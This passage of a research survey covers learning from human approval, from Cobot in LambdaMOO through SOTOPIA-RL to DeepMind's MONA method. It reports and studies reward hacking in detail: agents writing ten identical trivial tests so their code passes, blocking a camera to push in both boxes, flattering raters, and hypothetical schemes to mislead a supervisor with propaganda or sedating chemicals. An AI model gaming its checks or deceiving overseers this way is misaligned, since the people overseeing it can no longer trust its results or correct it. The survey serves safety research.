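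ABLUF copes much better with trainers who praise a nearly right action than with trainers who punish the best action after bad luck. In the table of probabilities, punishment is about 40 times as likely for an action next to the best one as for the best action itself, so one unlucky punishment counts heavily against the best action. The dog trainers could see where both animals ended up, and perhaps they seldom punished a near miss. In simulations, ABLUF also beat I-SABL and UCB with trainers whose feedback followed no particular curve, as long as the best action was the most likely to be praised and the least likely to be punished. But it wouldn't suit a chatbot choosing between an apology and a refund, because those actions have no natural order.

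### An agent with 254 supervisors

All these methods assume a single supervisor, but Cobot, a software agent in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO, had to please whoever was in the room. Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO at Xerox PARC in 1990. It is set in a mansion, where users talk by typing and act with verbs such as "hug". *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes a learning version of Cobot that spent five months in the mansion's busy Living Room. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gives a longer account.

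Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics (in four ways), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start a roll call (in two ways). A roll call is a local word game in which someone announces a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky" and everybody who agrees joins in.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" to give Cobot feedback. Hugs counted as weaker rewards and spanks as weaker punishments, since users already gave Cobot both. Cobot attributed every signal to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently. But it also chatted and answered questions, so some signals were about something else.

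Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of the people present. Users' tastes differed, so Cobot's behaviour had to depend on who was there. Adding the presence or absence of some 250 people to a single state would have made that state far too large to learn from fewer than 700 examples a month. Separate policies also stopped a few enthusiastic trainers from deciding how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

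For each user, the state recorded:

- how active the user was, how much attention others paid them, and how many of the people present were their regular companions
- how often people had recently used each of eight groups of verbs, such as smiling and grinning
- how busy the room was, and which room it was
- whether there had been a roll call recently, and whether Cobot had already used the phrase it had saved for the next one
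- a feature that was always on, for preferences that didn't depend on the situation

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, and only 15 did so 50 times or more. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random.

Cobot did learn the tastes of the users who trained it most. One, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions and loved roll calls, which the policy for M chose 99% of the time. User S gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred comments on the mood of the room. The policy for S chose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. When M or S came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards that user's taste, and when they left, its choice of actions became more even again.

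A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated itself. This is the same difficulty as the chatbot's third apology, but Cobot could learn to distinguish these situations because its state recorded recent roll calls.

The average reward fell over the five months, which would suggest failure in most reinforcement learning, but Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. Users valued novelty, so a joke popular in May might be annoying by August. Users also stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wanted, and even M and S gave less as their policies came to match their tastes. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, attribute the same decline in other studies to boredom and fatigue. Because contented and bored users can both give less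 feedback, Isbell and colleagues measured success by whether each policy matched what the user had rewarded. Cobot succeeded by this measure with its dedicated trainers, but that doesn't show whether they enjoyed its company more.

### Learning what a group punishes

Cobot learned only from what people did to it. In a group, an agent can also learn from what happens to others, as a new driver learns from hearing people honk at other cars. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents, built at DeepMind, that learn this way. The agents can't see each other's rewards or policies, but they all see every sanction.

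A sanction here is a zap. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, it either does so, which counts as disapproval, or doesn't, which counts as approval. Silence therefore always means approval. Each agent trains its own classifier on these events to predict p, the probability that the group would disapprove in the situation the agent currently sees. The agent then receives an extra reward when it zaps someone:

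+α if p is at least 0.5

−β if p is below 0.5

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The extra reward only teaches an agent to punish as the group does. The agent learns to behave as the group wants because the others zap it when it doesn't.

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which all agents do better if they work towards the same goal, but each has an incentive to leave the work to others. In the berry game, agents can replant patches with red, green or blue berries, and a colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get double reward for red berries and the other half for green. In the cleaning game, a river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents clean up one kind much more than the other. An agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey when it eats, so the others can recognise freeloaders. Agents can also zap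 each other. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it for another 25 steps.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the classifier, the leading berry colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents collected more total reward than agents without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to zaps. Agents with the classifier also did better in the cleaning game. They zapped each other about as often as agents without it in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped rather than from less zapping.

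In further tests on the cleaning game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents that saw every sanction. The classifier had to stop learning after 50 million steps, because when it continued, total reward rose sharply early on and then collapsed. The classifier may have forgotten that a behaviour was forbidden once agents stopped doing it. Or agents that had already reformed may have kept getting zapped out of habit, so that the classifier learned to classify their new behaviour as forbidden too. Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

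Several runs of the berry game ended with a field of mostly blue berries, although no agent prefers blue. Agents plant and zap almost at random at first. If they happen to plant slightly more blue and to zap those who don't plant it, the classifiers learn the pattern, the extra reward strengthens it, and agents soon zap anyone who plants red. The growth rule then sustains the norm. Suppose 80% of the field is blue and 10% red, and growth is proportional to a colour's share. A red patch then yields one berry for every eight on a blue patch, so even an agent that gets double reward for red earns only a quarter as much from it. If all the agents switched to red together, half would be better off and the rest no worse off, but no single agent has a reason to switch first.

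A harmful norm could form in the same way, since the classifier learns only what the group punishes, not whether the punishment does any good. Agents also zap each other to reach a berry first, and these selfish zaps count as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms. It would be a serious fault in a driverless car that learns local customs from honking. Their agents depended on visible colours to spot offenders, and no people took part, so it is unclear how well the method would work with human sanctions.

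### Splitting up the judgement of a conversation

In a conversation, the result depends partly on what the other person says, and often nobody can judge it until the end. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with such late judgements. It uses SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, for example in a negotiation. When the conversation ends, OpenAI's GPT-4o stands in for a human supervisor and scores how well each character achieved its goal.

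GPT-4o then rereads the conversation and gives each utterance a number from 0 to 1 for its contribution. The utterance's reward is

reward = final score × contribution

An utterance with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 therefore earns 4. GPT-4o does the same for two other dimensions, how well the character maintained the relationship and how much it learned. Yu and colleagues rescale each dimension to between 0 and 1 and average the three. An utterance that scores 0.9 for the goal, 0.3 for the relationship and 0.6 for knowledge averages 0.6.

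These labels rely on hindsight, which an agent doesn't have mid-conversation. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model to predict each label from the conversation up to that point. They then use the reward model to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, one utterance at a time. This learning is myopic, but each reward already includes a forecast of how the conversation will turn out.

They compared several ways of turning the final score into rewards. These are the goal scores on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, as judged by GPT-4o:

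| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None (the model only imitates GPT-4o's conversations) | 6.76 |
| The full final score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| The full score for one chosen utterance, 0 for the rest | 6.64 |
| The score divided among the utterances | 6.74 |
| The score times each utterance's own contribution | 7.21 |
| The same, averaged over goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

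The three simplest schemes did no better than imitation alone, and giving every utterance the full score did much worse. Hindsight also mattered a great deal, since the goal score was only 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation. A model rewarded only for maintaining the relationship achieved its goals as well (7.24) as one rewarded only for the goal.

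The full method scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios against a stronger conversation partner, GPT-4o, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. AMPO, a method that has the model reason at length before it replies, reached 7.50. On all 90 scenarios, the full method scored 8.31, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and another training method called EPO (8.41).

Yu and colleagues argue that the gains are not reward hacking, because they persisted with five different partners and five different language models as judges. Their human ratings support this only in part:

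| Training | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Utterance rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Utterance rewards for all three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Goal rewards for single utterances improved on the earlier method by almost 0.4 in both human and GPT-4o ratings. Adding the other two dimensions raised GPT-4o's rating by a further 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09, so most of that second gain seems specific to how GPT-4o rates.

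Hindsight makes the reward depend partly on luck, as in the waiter example. The same good utterance, with a contribution of 1, gets 9 in a conversation that happens to go well and 3 in one that goes badly. The reward model can average this out only if it is trained on many similar conversations. Judging by results can also reward dishonesty. Yu and colleagues mention that a misleading claim may help a negotiator get a better deal, and none of the three dimensions in the reward penalises a lie that the other side doesn't notice.

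### Many agents and one result

When many agents act at once, a supervisor may not know which one caused a bad result. *Learning behaviours*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis on agents that learn to act in line with moral values, studies this problem in a simulated power grid. Either 26 or 100 households, offices and schools share a limited supply of energy. At each step, an agent observes 11 continuous quantities, such as the time and the charge of its battery, and sets six others, such as how much energy to consume or sell. It then receives a reward based on how correct its action was.

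For most of the rewards, Chaput compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. If the grid's score for equal comfort is 0.80 with a household and 0.76 without it, that household's reward is 0.04, however well or badly the others behaved. A formula can do this subtraction for 100 agents at every step, but a person would have to imagine 100 versions of the grid, each missing a different household.

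Chaput's main algorithm, Q-SOM, handles continuous observations by learning 144 typical situations and 9 typical actions. It matches each new observation to the nearest typical situation and keeps an ordinary table of the value of each action in each situation. Its learning rate never decreases, so it can adapt when what counts as correct changes. In one test, the reward at first covered only overconsumption, with equality and then comfort added later. With 100 agents and a full year's pattern of demand, Q-SOM had an average score of 0.83, where scores closer to 1 are better. DDPG, a widely used deep learning algorithm, averaged 0.71, and MADDPG, a version of DDPG in which agents share data during training, averaged 0.62.

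Formulas, rather than people, judged the agents in these tests. The tests show that agents can follow a changing standard in a crowded environment if the judgements are exact and continuous. The judgements Cobot received were neither exact nor continuous. In the next stage of the thesis, Chaput replaces the formulas with separate judging agents, one for each moral value, which raises the question of what to do when they disagree.

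### Whose approval counts?

Shelton (2000) warns in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* that merging several users' rewards into one number, such as an average, can discard vital information and lead to the wrong solution. If one user gives Cobot's roll calls +1 and another gives them −1, the average is 0, the same as for an action nobody cares about. Cobot could please both users by starting roll calls when only the first is in the room, but it can't learn this from the average.

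Averaging pooled feedback also gives more weight to people who give feedback more often or more strongly. If Cobot had pooled all its feedback, User M would have influenced the ratings of nearly a fifth of the actions that anyone judged. Users could also repeat a signal to make it stronger. The strength of User S's feedback averaged about 1.5 per action, and M's about 1.0, so S would have had about 50% more influence than M on each action they judged, whether or not S cared more. Giving each person present an equal say avoids both problems, but it requires a separate model for each person, and most of Cobot's users never gave enough feedback to train one.

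Even with good models of everyone, the rule for combining them matters. Suppose a cleaning robot predicts how much each of three residents would approve of two plans, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Residents' approval | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Vacuum tomorrow | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.6 |

Vacuuming now has the higher average score, although one resident would hate it. Waiting has the higher product and the higher lowest score. Chaput tried both a weighted sum and a product for combining overconsumption with comfort, and notes that a product doesn't let a high score make up for a low one. However, a product lets any resident block a plan by giving it 0. It also needs a scale without negative numbers, because otherwise two negative scores for disapproval would multiply to a positive score, which would count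 as approval.

The agents in the berry game remove disagreement altogether, which goes further than averaging it. If 40% of the group would punish some behaviour, the classifier puts p below 0.5, and anyone who punishes that behaviour loses β. The minority learns to stop punishing it. After a while the sanctions look unanimous, and an observer who learned the group's values from them would conclude that everybody had always agreed.

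Disagreement between supervisors can also produce the same average approval as bad luck. Route B's average of 0.2 came from one supervisor who judged it by its results. The average would be the same if five supervisors judged a perfectly predictable action and three approved while two disapproved. More labels would improve the robot's estimate of the route in the waiter's case, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement among the five supervisors. The robot can tell the two cases apart only if it has stored who gave each signal and what they had just seen happen.

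## Can approving actions before their results are known prevent reward hacking?

A supervisor who judges the robot waiter's route by the results she expects won't blame the robot when a guest stands up at the wrong moment. Judging actions by their expected results may also protect against reward hacking. An agent rewarded for actual results can learn to make them look good by any method that works, including ones nobody has thought of. If it is rewarded only for actions its supervisor expects to be useful, it gains nothing from a scheme she can't foresee.

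### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the study in which people compared short video clips, proposed a design he called an approval-directed agent. Before each action, the agent estimates how highly its supervisor would rate every option if she thought about it at length, and takes the option with the highest estimate rather than aiming at an outcome. An approval-directed chess program plays the move its supervisor would think best, even if a goal-directed program would choose a different move that is more likely to win.

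Christiano accepted this handicap because he expected approval-directed agents to do less harm when they failed. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem, since they would correct it. An approval-directed agent whose supervisor rates actions carelessly will just act carelessly, and somebody will notice. The supervisor's task is also easier. She would have to evaluate every future a very capable agent might bring about in order to choose its goal, but she needs to understand only the current decision to rate an action. If a design choice turns out badly, she can approve of actions that reverse it. Christiano hoped that developers would start with simple agents and ordinary supervisors, and improve both together.

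Christiano also considered several objections. One is that predicting approval may itself require goal-directed reasoning. For example, the agent might run a calculation because the result would improve its predictions. He replied that the agent could choose its internal steps by approval too, and run the calculation because the supervisor would approve. The agent can't choose every step this way, because predicting the supervisor's approval takes further steps. At the lowest level, the program executes its next instruction, but this is also true of goal-directed agents.

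A more serious objection is that the supervisor will rate some bad actions highly because she misunderstands them, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will find them. One reader imagined an agent that tries every possible action on a simulated supervisor and finds one whose description brainwashes her. Christiano hoped that having the supervisor also approve the agent's internal steps would help, because she wouldn't approve of a search for her own mistakes. But she would have to understand those steps, which is hard to expect if she already misunderstands the agent's actions.

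The scale of her ratings also matters. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes she knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If she would instead give −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that is about to fall, the expected rating is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the agent stays off.

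Christiano at first doubted that developers could get such an agent by training a black box, a system whose behaviour they can reward but whose internal workings they don't control. He later changed his mind, which leaves the question of what the training should reward.

### Hacks that take one step or several

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind that builds on Christiano's idea. MONA targets only one of two kinds of reward hacking.

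In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion to earn a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and none of them is sufficient alone, as when a robot covers a camera and later does something the camera would have caught.

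In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. A long plan gives the agent more options, lets it use early steps to tamper with the evaluation of later ones, and can lead it into situations that no person has experienced. Both assumptions are reasonable for small steps, but much less plausible if a single step can be, say, a whole computer program.

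### What MONA maximises

An agent trained in the ordinary way maximises its return, which includes later rewards. Under MONA, it chooses the action a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term, r_I, is the immediate reward from the task, which is often zero until the task is finished. The second, r_A, is the supervisor's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The formula includes no later rewards, so the optimisation is myopic, but the agent can still learn long plans if the supervisor approves of each step.

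Ordinary training estimates the value of the next state from the rewards the agent goes on to collect. MONA replaces this estimate with the supervisor's opinion, r_A. If r_A equals the value of the next state for an agent that acts optimally from then on, MONA produces an optimal policy.

An overseer's forecast can be imperfect and still teach the agent to outperform her. Suppose she always drives to work by a road that takes 30 minutes. When asked about a side street, she sees that it would take 5 minutes to reach a junction from which she needs another 15. An agent that imitates her takes 30 minutes. A MONA agent that loses one point per minute compares −30 with −5 − 15 = −20 and takes the side street. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if r_A is the value of the next state under an expert's policy and the agent optimises perfectly, it does at least as well as the expert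 from every state.

### Why a later reward stops mattering

The main theorem concerns what an agent has an incentive to control. It relies on a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that an agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that action.

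In a task with three steps, one path from the first action is

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

where s₁ is the state that the action directly affects. Ordinary training counts the last reward, r₃, in favour of the first action. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence everything along the path, including the state in which somebody will evaluate its final step. MONA counts only two rewards for the first action, and the paths to them are short:

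a₁ → s₁ → r_I

a₁ → s₁ → r_A

Neither passes through s₂, s₃ or r₃, so the agent gains nothing from preparing them. Even if it is able to set up a hack, it gets no reward for starting one.

The proof depends on which arrows the diagram contains. If the supervisor waits to see s₃ before approving, the diagram needs an extra arrow from s₃ to r_A. The incentive then returns, because a path runs from the first action through all three states to a reward that counts.

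The theorem also does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the supervisor that a useless action will help. It describes the incentives that training creates, not what the agent will do. Farquhar and colleagues accept that each step of a hack might happen to look best to the supervisor, or that an agent might have acquired its own goals and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later.

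### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

A second copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1. It was told to check whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten together covered the problem. This grade counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. An agent could therefore do well by writing correct tests that almost any program would pass.

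Suppose thorough tests get a grade of 1 and trivial ones 0.9, and the agent's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the penalty for length, the rewards are:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

MONA favors thorough tests because it rewards the tests only for their own grade, whereas ordinary training also counts the later reward for code that passes them, which favors trivial tests. The grades are the same in both cases.

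Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation, with ten runs of each method. The model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to hack. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list, which took eight more characters and lowered its reward by 0.016.

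Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer. It collected more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. In another experiment, where a language model reviewed loan applications, ordinary training also led to multi-step reward hacking, while MONA avoided it.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, why the method worked here at all. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct too, so a grader that checks only correctness should score them as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner answered that the model wouldn't start out writing trivial tests, and that the grader probably favored fuller ones slightly despite its instructions. His team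 hadn't tried a grader without this bias.

Lindner considers the grader a fair model of a person who can't evaluate tests properly but finds ten identical ones odd. That seems right, but it means the claim for MONA should be more modest. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise the hack, but she has to like its first step slightly less than honest work. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the agent's initial behaviour.

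### An agent that blocks a camera

The third experiment involved more steps and a simpler world. An agent moves around a grid of 16 cells that contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. It earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the attempt ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first as well.

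For example, if the honest solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, they earn 0.92 and 1.80, so an agent that maximises its return will choose the hack. But blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so a myopic agent has no reason to do it unless the supervisor approves.

To simulate her approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of each state for an agent that pushes one box into the hole and stops. Moving a box towards the camera usually delays that, so it scores lower than moving the box towards the hole. On average over ten runs each, neural networks trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour, while those trained in the ordinary way learned the hack.

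To test whether MONA works only because its agents never find the hack, Farquhar and colleagues used it to train an agent that always hacked. The agent stopped hacking in about as many steps as a new agent needs to learn the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes which actions are rewarded, and doesn't just keep agents from discovering the hack.

The approval in these tests came from a solved version of the task, which no real supervisor has. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added random noise to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. With exact approval, the agent could learn the task by optimising one step ahead, and it hacked when it optimised far ahead. With noisy approval, it had to optimise further ahead to do well. Even when the noise was large, some number of steps let it perform well without hacking. But they found that number by checking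 for the hack, which a designer can't do without knowing what the hack is.

An agent trained with no approval had to look further ahead to learn the task, but it hacked less than an agent trained with very noisy approval. Myopia keeps the agent from hacking, and approval helps it do the task well despite being myopic.

An agent that looks further ahead can get less reward. Farquhar and colleagues built a small task where an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the better path looks worse after two steps. For the same reason, they can't prove that an agent that looks only a given number of steps ahead will never find a hack that takes more steps. It might take the first steps just because they happen to bring reward, and then be close enough to see the rest.

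Random mistakes by a human supervisor may do less damage than one would expect. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah describes an agent booking a restaurant table. If the supervisor wrongly approves a click on "Menu", she can approve going back next and then clicking "Book". The agent takes more steps but still books the table. Shah also suggests showing her the screen that appears immediately after each click, which would prevent many such mistakes. This is compatible with the theorem because the agent already has an incentive to influence the state that immediately follows its action.

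### Approval that looks at results

Checking what actually happens after an action could improve the supervisor's forecasts, but it can also bring back multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues found this even with a cautious version, which they tried in one of their tasks for language models. After the agent's first step, a separate model that was no longer learning finished the task, and its result served as approval for that step. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later actions, but it learned to exploit the other model's tendencies instead.

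They arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the supervisor decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help if she finished the task herself | The agent can't use any plan that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | She may misjudge it |
| She asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | They may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from a hack |
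| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and looks at the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right most often, and they used it in the main experiments with language models. The table also rules out a popular kind of step-by-step reward, used in SOTOPIA-RL, in which software scores each step by working backwards from the final result. An utterance that sets up a misleading result later still earns a share of the credit, even though SOTOPIA-RL's training looks myopic.

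*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing people a simulated outcome before they give feedback, because an AI system they have been talking to may have influenced what they expect to happen. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that this generally reduces misalignment. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the proposal addresses flattery, a single-step hack, but risks bringing back multi-step hacks. They would rather keep relying on the supervisor's forecasts and help her make better ones. Both methods have a real weakness, since an agent may be able to mislead the supervisor when she makes her forecast or arrange what she sees afterwards.

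### How this differs from TAMER

TAMER also sets γ to 0 and leaves looking ahead to the supervisor. Knox and Stone chose this because it made learning easier and because over-generous praise trapped far-sighted agents in positive circuits. Those circuits fit the definition of multi-step reward hacking, since the corridor robot's step left is worth taking only because of the step right that follows. Myopic agents avoided one kind of multi-step hack years before MONA, although their designers saw the hack as a failure to finish the task.

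MONA also bars the supervisor from using an action's actual results to judge it. TAMER's designers assumed that supervisors would judge actions by their expected consequences, but let them wait for the real ones. The people who trained Deep TAMER to bowl mostly waited to see how many pins fell. This did no harm, because the agent can't easily make a bad roll look good. In the camera task, a supervisor who waited for the final score and then praised the earlier steps would be rewarding the agent for blocking the camera, even with γ at 0.

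### When the forecast contains the hack

A supervisor who never looks at results still has to imagine them, and Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that this can bring reward hacking back. In an example that Filan takes from Ngo, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book that will contain propaganda for AI. When the supervisor imagines the finished book, she either sees only that it will sell well or imagines being won over by it. She approves the paragraph, and the system earns reward for the first step of a long-term plan to mislead her.

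Lindner agreed that a policy like this could get the highest possible approval, but he doubted that training would find it, because training changes an agent gradually and each change has to earn more approval than the agent's previous behavior. Filan then described a case in which gradual changes would be enough to reach such a policy. A system that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The supervisor foresees that she will like it and approves, so the system makes the next one a little stronger. Lindner's only answer was that such cases seem unlikely.

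In their discussion, the danger arises when the supervisor foresees a high reward but not how the agent will get it. If she doesn't foresee the reward, she doesn't approve the first step of the hack. If she foresees both the reward and the method, she disapproves. Lindner thinks a person who imagines events step by step would rarely foresee only the reward, but a prediction market easily could. In another of Filan's examples, a manager lets an AI system set up a company to pursue some target. She can tell that the company will probably reach the target, but not how. Lindner said that approving on that basis amounts to rewarding the outcome in advance, and that his team had no general method for avoiding it.

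### Learning the approval model

If there were thousands of actions to judge, a developer would probably train an approval model to stand in for the supervisor. Heath tried this in the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026). He trained two simple classifiers on examples of an agent's actions. One predicts the probability that an action is part of the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it is part of a hack. The approval score is the first probability minus the second, so an action with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.5.

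Heath compared his best learned model with results that Google DeepMind had released for the other two methods:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval model | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned model's zero rate of hacking is much less impressive than the zero above it, because the agent behaved as intended about one time in eight and otherwise mostly failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

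This agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while DeepMind's trained for about a million. An attempt can last 50 steps, so 1,536 steps may be only about 31 attempts. Blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes a long series of correct moves, and an agent trained in the ordinary way so briefly might not have learned it either. With more training, the agent could have learned the intended behaviour, or it could have found errors in the approval model and started to hack. Heath also ran most settings only once, so luck may explain some of the differences between them.

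The result is also limited because one of the classifiers learned from examples of hacking, which requires someone who can recognise the hack, and MONA is meant for situations in which nobody can. A more relevant test would train the approval model on forecasts from people who hadn't been told about the camera trick, and would run for a million steps.

### What the agent gives up

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy if the supervisor doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance.

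Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the drawback. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Go programs have discovered some opening moves that look wrong to people at first but make sense after they play out another ten moves or so. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass its teacher. Lindner liked the idea and expected the program to become much better than its supervisor, because people can recognise good moves they would never have found. Similarly, in his own research he often sees that a student's proposal is excellent, although he wouldn't have thought of it.

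Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much the developer trusts the reward. In Go, the reward for winning matches the goal exactly, so a move that leads to a win is good even if it baffles people. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and the supervisor can't tell which. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and for special cases in which even a rare undetected failure would be unacceptable.

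MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the test-writing task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs removed the advantage of this trick, but that worked only because the researchers knew about it. A chatbot can likewise use a single reply to flatter or mislead the person who rates it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its actions so that the supervisor can forecast better, but they note that this makes single-step hacking more likely, because the agent can also use the explanation to mislead her.

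The designer can limit such hacks by choosing shorter steps. In Lindner's example, the supervisor of a research agent could stop it after an hour and judge whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He recommends the longest step in which the agent can't do catastrophic or irreversible harm, since longer steps leave it more room to find good strategies. As agents become more capable, they can do more in an hour, so the safe length shrinks and the supervisor has to make more judgements.

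## What happens when language models are trained on approval?

Under MONA, the designer limits hacking by choosing how much an agent may do before the supervisor judges it. Developers who train language models on approval face a similar choice, because they can treat an answer as one action or as several hundred.

### What counts as an action?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the finest scale, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A developer can also treat a reasoning step, a whole answer or a whole conversation as one action.

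Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a weekend in Lisbon. The chatbot asks about the budget, the user answers, the chatbot writes a plan, and the user clicks thumbs-up. What the click means depends on the scale:

| Action | What the thumbs-up credits |
|---|---|
| Token | Every word of the plan, although the user judged no single word |
| Step | Nothing definite, until someone says which part of the plan was good |
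| Answer | The plan, but not the question about the budget |
| Conversation | The question and the plan alike |

Developers often decide this through how they set up training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta treats the earlier conversation as fixed and trains only the next reply, which sets γ to 0 for the conversation. A thumbs-up then looks like exactly the feedback TAMER requires, one approval for one action in one state.

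The model still has to produce the answer token by token, and the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

log π(answer) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + …

Training that makes the Lisbon plan more likely raises this whole sum, including the terms for tokens that give a wrong museum opening time. Such errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out over many rated answers, as other misplaced credit does.

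### Labels for single reasoning steps

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels rating single steps in solutions to mathematics problems as good, bad or neutral. They trained a process reward model to predict these labels. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so a solution with three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 would score 0.17.

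For the test, a language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the researchers took the answer from the highest-scoring solution. That answer was right for 78.2% of the problems. Choosing solutions with a reward model that had learned only from whether final answers were correct gave 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

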